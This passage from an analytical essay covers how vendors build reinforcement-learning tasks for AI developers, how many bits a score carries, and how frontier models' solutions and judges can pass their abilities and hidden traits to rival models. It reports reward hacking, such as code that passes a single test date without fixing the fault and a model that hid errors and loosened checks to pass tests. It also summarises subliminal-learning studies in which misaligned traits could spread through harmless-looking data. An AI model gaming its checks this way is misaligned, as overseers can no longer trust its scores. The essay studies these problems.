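### Measuring difficulty and closing loopholes

Vendors measure a task's difficulty by running models on it. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range of roughly 2 to 70% for the desired pass rate. Foody gave a narrower rule of thumb at the Sequoia Capital event. Ideally, the model fails at the first attempt but succeeds once or twice in 16, a pass rate of roughly 6 to 13%.

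These thresholds refer to the model in training. Foody says Mercor runs ten rollouts of the model it wants to improve, but a vendor without access to a developer's unreleased model has to use a public one instead. Huzzle Labs, for example, advertises 33 sample environments for office work along with the average scores of Claude Opus 4.8 (19.6%) and GPT 5.5 (15.3%) on them.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 candidate tasks and runs Claude 16 times on each. It discards the tasks that Claude always solves. It cannot easily tell whether the tasks that Claude never solves are very hard or broken. It keeps the tasks that Claude solves a few times, since each success proves that the task is possible if the grader is sound. The finished collection then reflects the limits of Claude's ability, even if people wrote all the tasks. The buyer gets this information without querying Claude.

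Browser Use relies on a stronger model to check whether its hardest tasks can be completed. The company measures difficulty with MiniMax M3, which is cheap to run, and passes the tasks that M3 never completes to Claude Opus 4.8. In one batch, Claude completed about a third of them, and the company added these to its collection as hard but possible. Without a stronger model, it would have had to discard those tasks or pay people to attempt them.

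Tasks at the edge of Claude's ability do not suit every buyer. If Claude solves a task once in ten attempts, a much weaker model might solve it once in 1,000, and would then need about 1,000 rollouts, on average, to produce both a success and a failure. A developer with a weaker model may get more from tasks that Claude usually solves.

Developers can also select for difficulty without a frontier model. Envs-FORGE uses the trainee's own results. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces many of the rollouts with a small classifier that uses a fixed model's internal activity to predict how often the trainee would solve a task. Rewarding a task-writing model according to this prediction roughly doubled the rate at which it produced coding tasks of suitable difficulty.

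It is open to dispute whether choosing tasks counts as a contribution from the model that chooses them. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5 writes practice tasks for an agent that operates desktop programs, using the agent's results from the previous round. The agent's score in a presentation program rose from 34.2 after the first round to 40.7 after the third. The researchers argue that the gains do not come from a stronger outside model, because GPT-5 cannot navigate such programs itself. GPT-5 therefore probably did not teach the agent where to click, but it could still have contributed by choosing good tasks. The agent did substantially worse when it practised on random tasks, but these were also chosen without using its earlier results, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from GPT-5's judgement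 and how much from that feedback.

The vendor also has to find ways a model could score well without doing the work, which one founder told Barber and Denain takes "many many iterations". In the billing task, a model might write code that accepts the one date used in the test without fixing the fault. An engineer who reads the trace can add a second date to the test. At Mercor, automated checks and human reviewers examine the ten rollouts to see whether the scores match the quality of the work. The finished grader blocks the tricks found in the rollouts, so the buyer benefits from the strong model's failures as well as its successes. A model that seldom cheats will expose fewer loopholes, and a vendor may have to instruct it to look for them.

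### Rival models in the same product

Will Brown of Prime Intellect remarked in June 2026 that vendors use both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make tasks that they sell to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, each company's model helps train the other's. Brown is well placed to know, but he is a single source, and he named no vendors and gave no volumes.

Other vendors' accounts support the first half of it. To prepare the rubric for a task, Browser Use runs nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and MiniMax on it twice each. An agent built on Claude Fable 5 then reads the 18 traces, checks facts on the live web and writes the rubric. Snorkel has run Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex on its tasks, although Crawford describes this as a way to compare tasks that had passed its checks with tasks that had failed. At the Sequoia Capital event, Foody said that the experts who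 fill Mercor's data rooms should "definitely" use Claude, ChatGPT or whatever other model helps them.

The evidence about who buys the resulting tasks is weaker. Yue says that Browser Use has the right to sell the requests it collects, but names no customers. Foody said Mercor had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, though the customers who prefer these tend to be newer developers. A large part of Mercor's business is custom data, for which it assigns separate teams to its most important customers. Abundant, whose guide recommends Claude Code for repairs, is one of the companies that ChinaTalk named in connection with work for Chinese developers. None of this shows that a particular task containing Claude's work went to a particular rival. Still, a vendor that uses these tools every day and serves several developers seems unlikely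 to avoid selling such tasks to rivals.

Some buyers object to the practice. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI in that work. A researcher at one of the newer developers asked Barber and Denain how anyone can make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". A buyer who pays for an expert's judgement may unknowingly receive a model's. Contractors who hide their use of a model also make it harder for the vendor to know which developer's model contributed to a task.

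### The balance of human and model work

Foody said in the June interview that Mercor was spending more on tokens "for our internal agents" than on its employees. By November, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, put spending on running models at three times employee salaries. This figure does not measure what share of Mercor's tasks machines make, because internal agents may do recruitment, software development or customer support as well as quality control. It also leaves out the experts, whom Mercor pays as contractors and who, according to Podcast Digest, were receiving more than $3 million a day in June.

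Mercor's accounts give a rough upper limit on what it spends on tokens to make tasks. If the company is still profitable, as Foody said it was in June, it must pay for tokens and salaries out of the third of its revenue that does not go to contractors. It spends three dollars on tokens for every dollar of salary, so tokens can take at most a quarter of revenue. Even if all those tokens went into making tasks, they would cost no more than three-eighths of what Mercor pays contractors.

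Spending is a poor guide to how much models and people each contribute, though, because models are so much cheaper. Claude generated 1,040 environments for $80, which would pay for about half an hour of a lawyer's time at $150 an hour.

Hours give a better idea of how much work people still do. Foody said Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to nearly 5,000 people working full time, and that growth was accelerating. At $3 million a day, this comes to about $110 an hour, so the two figures are consistent. He also gave the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours. Models may be making each expert more productive, but they have not reduced Mercor's total demand for experts.

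Foody argues that a model cannot reliably measure what lies beyond its own ability. If a developer trying to improve Claude Fable asks it to write the grading criteria for its own mistakes, he said, perhaps half the criteria will be right and half wrong, which is too noisy for training. Mercor sells expert labour, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Yue disagrees, arguing that grading a task is a different problem from solving it. Frontier models complete fewer than 10% of Browser Use's tasks perfectly, but a model that sees 18 attempts and can check the facts may still work out the right answer. As evidence, Yue reports that regrading the same trace changes fewer than 1% of the individual verdicts, which shows that the grader is consistent but not that it is correct. For work that depends on professional judgement, such as a legal memo, Foody's position seems safer for now.

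He allows exceptions for some programming tasks and for what he calls distilling. He said a model worse than Moonshot's Kimi K3 "can definitely learn from tasks K3 is creating". The distilling exception matters more for the vendor route than the totals of hours and tokens do. A leading developer has no stronger model to write its tasks, so it needs people who can do what its model cannot. A trailing developer can buy tasks from a vendor that uses a stronger model in place of some of those people. The newsletter andersonbcdefg argues that once models have a skill, environments that teach it lose almost all their value, because those models can cheaply supply unlimited practice material. That material also lowers the cost of catching up for a developer whose model still lacks the skill.

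## What a rival's model can learn from scores alone

Practice tasks can help a buyer's model even when the vendor supplies no answers. Suppose a developer buys the leap-day billing task as a prompt, a repository and a test suite, with no reference solution or trace. Claude may have written the tests, but the developer's model never sees a repair by Claude or anyone else. It makes its own attempts and gets a score for each.

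### Learning without answers

This can work because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Running the billing tests takes seconds and doesn't require knowing where the fault is.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. In several of the failures, it rewrote the invoice form without running the program. In both successes, it first reproduced the error and then traced it to the function that handles dates. GRPO makes everything in the two successful rollouts more likely, including irrelevant details such as variable names. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, explain why the useful behavior survives. Over many rollouts, the effects of irrelevant choices cancel because those choices appear in successes and failures alike, while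 the effects of helpful choices add up because they appear more often in successes. After training on a thousand such repairs, the model should reproduce errors more often, including in programs it has never seen.

### How many bits a score carries

Information theory limits what a model can learn from one score. If the score is pass or fail and the pass rate is p, the average information per rollout is at most

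H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and a score carries that much only at a pass rate of 50%. At 2%, a success is surprising and carries 5.6 bits, but it happens only once in 50 rollouts. Each failure carries about 0.03 bits, because nearly every rollout fails anyway. The average comes to about 0.14 bits.

A trace carries far more information than a score. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. At that rate, a trace of 5,000 tokens carries 15,000 bits, about as much as 100,000 scores at a 2% pass rate. Another model's trace is probably easier to predict than ordinary text, so each token would carry less, but even at a tenth of that rate the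 trace would match 10,000 scores.

A score also takes much more computing than a token of text, because the model has to write a whole rollout to get it. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and a later one used 23,000, so each score provided less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, Ord thinks a million tokens per rollout is a reasonable guess. By this reckoning, an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than an hour of pre-training.

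The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds in the essay *bits per sample* that weak models learn the least from scores. Raising the pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computing as raising it from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A model that starts weak would therefore spend most of its training at pass rates where scores carry almost no information.

The same limit applies to what scores can reveal about a frontier model's work. Suppose Claude wrote the tests for 1,000 tasks, and the buyer's model attempts each task 64 times with a pass rate of 25%. All 64,000 scores carry at most about 52,000 bits, which is less than four 5,000-token traces carry at Ord's rate. The buyer's model can hardly reconstruct Claude's factual knowledge from that. The prompts and files contain more information, but this kind of training does not teach the model to imitate them.

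### Why so few bits can matter so much

Training on scores works very well. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts R1-Zero's training at 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit each, the scores would take up less than 700 kilobytes, yet training on them raised the model's AIME accuracy about fivefold.

Thinking Machines also tested how much of a model has to change to absorb so little information. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. An add-on with 3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did as well as training all 8 billion.

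Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters to 13, which take up 26 bytes. Training them on scores raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83%. Part of the gain may come from presenting answers in the expected form, since the paper also cites an earlier result of 88% for the untrained model. Training 13 parameters on harder problems also raised the model's average on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training the whole model.

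In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren, who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, suggests that reinforcement learning can work with the few bits in a score because they all concern whether the model completed the task. Most of the bits in a text concern details, such as exact wording, that hardly matter for completing a task. Beren points out that reinforcement learning also works better than repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful traces, even though the traces contain more bits. Ord had already allowed for something like this, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

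In the billing task, Claude's tests might check the rule about century years. The buyer's model almost certainly learned that rule in pre-training, so it only has to learn to apply it when repairing date code, and a few failed attempts may be enough for that. If the test instead depended on an undocumented setting that the model had not encountered and could not look up, it would have almost no chance of learning that setting from pass-or-fail scores.

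### When the tasks are too hard

Under GRPO, a group of rollouts changes the model only if it contains both successes and failures. For G rollouts with pass rate p, the chance that they all succeed is p^G and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Maximum bits per rollout | Chance of a mixed group of 16 | Chance of a mixed group of 64 |
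|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | over 99% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% | 6% |

Tasks tuned to a leading model can therefore be poor value for a trailing one. Suppose Claude solves each of 1,000 tasks 10% of the time and a weaker model only 0.1% of the time. With 64 rollouts per task, almost all the tasks would give Claude a mixed group, but only about 60 would for the weaker model. If the tasks cost $1,000 each, the weaker model's developer would pay about $16,000 for each useful one. Even with 256 rollouts per task, only 23% of the groups would be mixed.

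Tasks seem to teach more when they are fitted to the model being trained. *Trace2World* (2026) compares two ways of generating tasks for an agent that operates apps. When the generator received the agent's earlier results, about 76% of the tasks produced varied scores over four attempts, compared with about 46% when it did not. The agent trained on the fitted tasks also scored higher on an outside benchmark, at 25.2% against 22.2%. The feedback made the tasks harder, so the others had presumably been too easy. A trailing developer that buys tasks made for Claude would have the opposite problem, because the tasks would be too hard for its model.

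*Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) describes training computer-use agents on tasks that target recorded weaknesses. The tasks helped most when they targeted the agent's own weaknesses rather than another agent's. This suggests that a rival's weaknesses are a poor guide to what one's own model needs, although the method also trains on a teacher's traces and so does not rely on scores alone.

A buyer can sometimes make a task that is too hard usable for training. In one example from *RLAnything* (2026), an agent failed every attempt at a task. After a language model added tips to the prompt based on the agent's errors, the pass rate rose from 0 to 12.5%, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start.

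Even a well-chosen collection of tasks stops improving a model after enough training. When the agent in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* kept training on its first batch of tasks, its performance peaked after 75 steps and then declined. A buyer would therefore need a steady supply of new tasks or a way to write its own.

### Experiments with tasks that models wrote

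He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, came close to testing whether a model can learn from scores alone. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to write small programs that each generate one kind of puzzle and check the answers. Claude wrote eight programs for each of about 100 keywords, such as "truth table" and "interval scheduling", and 418 programs passed the quality checks. The researchers used these to generate 16,000 puzzles and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the scores its answers received, without showing it any solutions by Claude.

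| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.8 | 14.0 |

Puzzles written by Anthropic's model improved Alibaba's model, even in mathematics, which the puzzles did not specifically cover. But some of the gains mean less than they seem to. A score of 14.3 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard is still poor, because always giving the most common answer scores 13.1. Claude also proposed some of the keywords after seeing one problem of each type from BIG-Bench Hard, which probably made the puzzles more like that test.

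He and colleagues then changed the source of the correct answers. The trained model scored 68.8 on BIG-Bench Hard when Claude worked out the answers by reasoning in words, 74.9 when Claude wrote code to calculate them, and 75.2 when Claude wrote code to check them. Code was clearly more reliable than Claude's own reasoning, but writing a checker was hardly better than writing a solver. The two can be much the same, as in one example where the checker solves the puzzle itself by finding the path across a grid with the lowest total weight.

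The variety of puzzles mattered more. With the total fixed at about 16,000 puzzles, the model scored 75.2 after training on 400 kinds, 69.9 after 100 and 71.2 after 25. If Claude contributed something a weaker author could not have, it may have been coming up with so many kinds of working puzzle.

Claude was much stronger than its student. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, tested an environment author without that advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B generated the tasks, simulated the user and the software tools' replies, and judged the results. The students practised calling tools, for instance querying a weather service for the right city and date. One student was another copy of Qwen3-8B. The table shows that student's scores on a tool-use benchmark with two sets of single-turn requests, called Non-Live and Live, and a set of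 longer conversations.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Non-Live | Live | Multi-Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3-8B | 89.7 | 82.2 | 46.4 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.5-397B | 88.4 | 79.2 | 41.3 |

The model apparently improved by practising in an environment simulated by a copy of itself. Tang and colleagues attribute this to information that the simulator has and the student lacks, such as the user's real goal and the tools the task requires. A judge with this information can recognise a good attempt without being a better agent. The improvement is not certain, since the 95% confidence intervals for the Multi-Turn scores before and after training overlap slightly, and the other two gains are small. Still, the same student did no better after training in environments that earlier researchers had built with stronger proprietary models, scoring 44.5 and 39.8 on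 Multi-Turn.

The simulator normally made tasks harder as the student improved. When the researchers fixed the difficulty at its highest level from the start, the gain on Multi-Turn fell from 6.5 to 1.6 points.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a student network that learned to operate websites by choosing among the links, buttons and fields on each page. It had fewer than 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An unnamed language model generated 500 practice sites, such as shops and banks, but only 48.6% of the tasks on them were possible. GPT-4 and conventional software found the faults, and the researchers' system repaired them, raising the figure to 94.8%. The next table gives success rates on three outside benchmarks.

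| Method | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted to reason before acting | 15.3 | 38.7 | 47.6 |
| Small network, unrepaired sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Small network, repaired sites, pass-or-fail scores | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Small network, repaired sites, partial credit | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

With partial credit for intermediate steps, the small network beat GPT-4, which had helped to check its practice sites. GPT-4 is an old model and had only the page's text to work from, so the comparison favors the small network. Still, the small network could hardly have copied from GPT-4 a skill that GPT-4 did not show under the same conditions. Partial credit accounts for a large part of the result, which fits the information argument, because a score with several levels can carry more than one bit.

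### Practice or transfer

If a student model gains as much from tasks written by a weak author as from tasks written by a strong one, it is benefiting from practice, and little of the strong author's ability needs to pass to it. A researcher could test this by training identical copies of one model on tasks written by a frontier model, by a model no stronger than the student, and by people. The three sets would need to match in subjects, number of tasks and the student's spread of pass rates, and an independent check would have to remove broken graders from all of them. The researcher would then test the students on tasks from another source. If the students trained on the frontier model's tasks did better, those tasks probably contained something that practice at the right difficulty does not explain. A stronger test would use two frontier models with different strengths, perhaps one better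 at law and the other at programming, and check whether their students differed in the same way.

The closest published experiment to this one is Tang and colleagues' swap of simulators. They tested three students on three sets of requests, and the 397-billion-parameter simulator gave the better result in only two of the nine cases. This is weak evidence against the idea that tasks written by a stronger model automatically train students better, because the large model was compressed and also played the user and the judge. A stricter judge, for example, could have made the training too hard.

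*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) reports a case in which the stronger model did design better training data. A model designed its own training data for problems involving several agents, and data from its partly trained version produced better results on every benchmark than data from its untrained version. The researchers think training had made the model better at diagnosing its remaining weaknesses, but a better solver may also simply write better problems. The comparison includes only these two versions, so it cannot separate the explanations.

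In *Learn from Weaknesses*, the teacher's strength mattered only up to a point. Claude Haiku 4.6, the weakest of three teachers, produced the smallest gains. The other two, EvoCUA-32B and Kimi K2.5, produced very similar students even though one was much better at the tasks.

A weak model can also write good questions when a strong model does the scoring. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher's probabilities guide the student at every token. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, training on maths questions the student wrote itself closed 68% of the gap to the teacher, while an existing bank of real questions closed 76%. Questions from a copy of the student trained to write useful ones closed 90%.

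These results suggest that a task author has to be good enough to write sound tasks of suitable difficulty, and that ability beyond that helps less. But the student models were small and the tasks fairly simple. For a legal or engineering task that takes an expert ten hours, a frontier model may be the only model good enough to write a sound version, and a vendor without one would have to rely on people.

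### New abilities or more reliable ones

How much scores can help a trailing developer also depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model. Many researchers think it mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *bits per sample* presents this as a consequence of the arithmetic, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from its scores. The experiment with 13 parameters also supports this view. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, which cannot hold much mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models on GSM8K, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems.

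However, reinforcement learning has clearly produced new abilities in games. *bits per sample* itself cites Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo found without any human example. AlphaGo trained against itself, which kept its chance of winning near 50% and so kept its results informative. Ord notes that systems for Go and Atari games improved through the range of human ability without slowing down. Each system learned only one game, though, and Ord expects language models to follow a similar pattern, improving greatly in the areas that developers train and less elsewhere. If so, a rival that buys accounting tasks gets a model that is better at accounting but not generally stronger.

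Beren takes a position between the two. Reinforcement learning can move a model's parameters only a short distance, but in a large model that can change behaviour a great deal, so a small update is poor evidence that the model learned little. The starting point can also move, as when the tips in *RLAnything* turned an impossible task into one the agent sometimes solved.

For long tasks, the distinction between ability and reliability partly disappears. Suppose a job has 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the job about 1% of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, it will complete the job 67% of the time. The model may have learned nothing new about any single step, but a customer would say that it can now do the job. A trailing developer could therefore gain a lot commercially, even if the sceptics are right about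 what reinforcement learning adds.

Both camps agree that a model must sometimes succeed at a task before scores can help it improve. Developers try to ensure this with what Beren calls "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text resembling the work it will later practise. If a trailing developer's model never solves a purchased task, the developer needs such text, and a stronger model's solution to the same task would be an obvious choice.

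## Solutions and model judges supplied with a task

A vendor can include such a solution with the task, and can also supply a rubric or a model judge that applies one. These give the buyer's model much more information than a pass or fail from a test suite. If a frontier model produced them, the vendor route becomes close to direct distillation.

### Imitating a packaged solution

The reference solution to the leap-day task may be three changed lines of code. A trace of the same repair is thousands of tokens long, because it records every file Claude opened, every command it ran and its reasoning in between. If the vendor used Claude to produce either one, the buyer gets a sample of Claude's output without querying Claude.

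The buyer might only run the solution against the tests to check the grader, in which case its model never trains on Claude's work. It might instead use the solution as an answer key. Barber and Denain describe a spreadsheet task whose grader compares the model's output with a reference solution. If Claude made a mistake in such a solution, training would reward the buyer's model for repeating it. The buyer can also fine-tune its model on the solution, so the model learns indirectly from Claude's output.

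During fine-tuning, the buyer's model reads Claude's trace instead of attempting the task, and no grader is involved. The model assigns a probability p to each token Claude wrote, and training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of −ln p over all those tokens. Suppose Claude checks the year 2100 at a point where the buyer's model would do so only once in 1,000 attempts. If the check is counted as one token, it adds 6.9 to the sum, while a step that the buyer's model would take nine times in ten adds only 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the places where Claude does something the buyer's model would be unlikely to do. With scores alone, the model would have only a 6% chance of trying that check at least once in 64 rollouts.

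Imitation also copies irrelevant details that would mostly cancel out in training on many scored rollouts. A model that imitates a single trace from Claude learns Claude's method, but also its variable names and any false starts it recovered from.

A packaged solution is thus most valuable to a developer whose model rarely solves the task itself. This fits what one founder told Barber and Denain, that trailing developers lean towards supervised fine-tuning, though this was only an impression. Another interviewee said that fine-tuning had been growing for tool use in particular. Fine-tuning is more practical where good traces are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. Vendors often don't know what buyers do with their products, so a vendor could know that Claude wrote its solutions without knowing whether any model had trained on them.

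### What imitation added in Xiaomi's experiment

Xiaomi has published results that show how much each kind of training can add. It released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026) and has also released about 7,000 training tasks. Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes how researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on data that MiMo had generated, then trained the resulting model on the released tasks with reinforcement learning, separately for each field.

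| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | After imitating MiMo | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |

On these seven public benchmarks, imitation added an average of 12.1 points and reinforcement learning another 5.9. The gains on Xiaomi's own four benchmarks were larger, but those benchmarks resemble the training tasks. The comparison favours imitation because it came first, when gains were easier to make. Xiaomi reports no run that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3.5-9B.

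The quantity of data also matters. Xiaomi used 77.4 billion tokens for the imitation stage, of which the model learned to reproduce 27.2 billion. A vendor that supplied a long trace of 100,000 tokens with each of 10,000 tasks would deliver one billion tokens. The experiment shows that one company's model can learn a great deal from another's traces, but a buyer of packaged solutions should expect its model to learn less.

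Some of the gain came from the model learning to use unfamiliar tools. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and passes its commands to the computer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B solved 58.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one of Xiaomi's harnesses and only 36.4% in another. After fine-tuning, it solved 61.7% in the first and 63.9% in the second. The large improvement in the second harness probably came more from learning to operate it than from learning to repair software.

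On-policy distillation, in which teacher models guide a student's own attempts, can copy a model more effectively than training on ready-made traces. Xiaomi (2026) reports that a student trained this way by several specialised teachers kept nearly all of their ability and did better than one fine-tuned on ready-made data. A vendor could not put this guidance in a package, because the teachers have to respond to each new attempt.

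### How a judge's preferences become a reward

In a follow-up to the billing task, the model might write a note telling customers about the rejected invoices. No test suite can grade this note, so the vendor supplies a rubric with three weighted criteria: correct dates (0.5), an explanation of what the customer should do (0.3), and a professional style (0.2). The score is the total weight of the criteria the judge considers met.

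The buyer's model writes four notes. Notes A and B are equally good, but A is in plain language and B is in the polished style that the judge would use. C and D are also polished, but C leaves out the instructions and D gives a wrong date. The table shows each note's score from three judges, with its advantage under GRPO in brackets.

| Note | Fair judge | Judge that marks down plain style | Same judge, also missing the wrong date |
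|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, plain | 1.0 (+0.94) | 0.8 (+0.28) | 0.8 (−0.58) |
| B: correct, polished | 1.0 (+0.94) | 1.0 (+1.39) | 1.0 (+0.96) |
| C: no instructions, polished | 0.7 (−0.47) | 0.7 (−0.28) | 0.7 (−1.35) |
| D: wrong date, polished | 0.5 (−1.41) | 0.5 (−1.39) | 1.0 (+0.96) |

Training with the fair judge reinforces A and B equally. The judge that favours polish reinforces B much more strongly than A. When that judge also misses the mistake in D, the average score rises above A's score. Training then makes the model less likely to write a correct note like A and more likely to write an incorrect one like D, even though A's score hasn't changed.

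An occasional mistake of this kind matters little if the judge errs at random, since the effects should mostly cancel over thousands of notes, but a consistent preference adds up. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases of model judges, including a preference for their own outputs, text in a similar style and longer answers. If Claude were the judge, the buyer's model could come to write more like Claude without being trained on any of Claude's prose.

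If Claude wrote the rubric and the buyer's own model applies it, Claude has set the criteria and their weights, but the buyer's model judges whether each note meets them. If the vendor's grader instead sends every note to Claude for scoring, the buyer gets much the same service as a developer that queries Claude directly as a grader, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

### Judges in the MiMo release

Xiaomi's release includes both kinds of grader. About 3,000 software engineering tasks come with tests, and another 1,000 tasks require the model to reproduce security flaws, which simple rules can check. About 1,000 office and professional tasks use rubrics, and 2,000 website design tasks use visual grading. A developer that downloads the rubric tasks has to find a model to judge at least some of the criteria, and the website tasks probably need a judge that can interpret images. The grading would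 then reflect the preferences of whichever model the developer chose.

For its own training on professional tasks, Xiaomi used an earlier-stage version of MiMo as the judge, so the judgements came from within the company. The researchers looked for ambiguous criteria by checking whether verdicts differed between repeated runs of one model and between different models. They note that consistent verdicts do not prove that a rubric measures success, so they also had an agent read attempts by stronger and weaker models and revise criteria that rejected good work or accepted incomplete work.

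They also used judges on some of the easier programming tasks, where an agent had written a rubric for the code and another for the way the model worked. The reward for a rollout was

R = R_test × S_solution × S_behaviour

Here R_test is 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and the other two terms are the judge's scores. A passing repair with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, while one with 0.6 and 0.5 earns 0.30. With tests alone, both would earn 1, and the model would learn nothing from a group in which every repair passed. With the judge, the model can still learn from such a group, but it learns only the judge's standards, because it already passes the tests. Those standards cover habits the tests can't measure, such as gathering evidence before changing code.

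Xiaomi tested a related method on the smaller MiMo model, in which a judge compares the repairs in a group and gives more credit to the better ones. Without the judge, the model's attempts quickly grew longer and its pass rate became hard to improve. The model also picked up bad habits, such as hiding errors and loosening checks to get past the tests. With the judge, it wrote smaller repairs that were easier to maintain. This shows that a judge's preferences can change how a model works, here for the better.

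The experiment with two copies of Qwen3-8B suggested that a judge can be useful without being more capable than its student. Tang and colleagues call improvement that comes from the environment's design a structural gain, and improvement that comes from the simulating model's superior ability a transfer gain. If a rival improved under a Claude judge, much of that improvement might have come from a sensible rubric that a weaker model could have applied.

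The quality of Xiaomi's tests is in dispute. The company says it deleted later changes from each repository's history and had an agent search for leaked answers until it found none. But CMLKevin and Sun reported leaks in two-thirds of the released environments, which is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's account. Perhaps the released tasks differed from the ones Xiaomi cleaned, but a developer would be wise to check them for leaks before training on them.

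### Hidden traits

A solution can also carry traits of the model that wrote it, including traits no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers with no reference to owls. A student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. The same method could pass on misaligned behaviour through data that looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues found that traits were passed on only when the teacher and student shared a base model, the trained network from which both had started.

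If that condition always held, a solution written by Claude could not pass hidden traits to Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. Those models could still pick up Claude's visible habits, since any model can learn to imitate text it is trained on.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how strict the condition is. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained models from the OLMo and Qwen families on each other's numbers and found no transfer. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that loved dogs, Qwen chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours did pass between Pythia and OLMo models, and between versions of the same model with different starting points. Pooled over six preferences, the effect was statistically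 significant in every one of these comparisons.

The effect is also unreliable between models that share a base. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original claims, but the strength of the effect varied by trait and task, and one model showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training with LoRA adapters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models, which matter most for the vendor route, to future work.

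Model judges can also transmit hidden traits. Magistrali and colleagues had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write number sequences and told another copy, the judge, to love a particular animal. For each prompt, they picked the sequences that this instruction made most and least probable for the judge. Training a student model on these choices increased its preference for the animal, and reversing the choices reduced it, although the effect was weak for pandas.

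*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a setup closer to the way developers train on scores. Student models with one to two billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored each list by how probable it was. The students trained with GRPO on their own lists, without any text written by the judge. Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the difference between the two students' preferences matched the difference between their judges' preferences.

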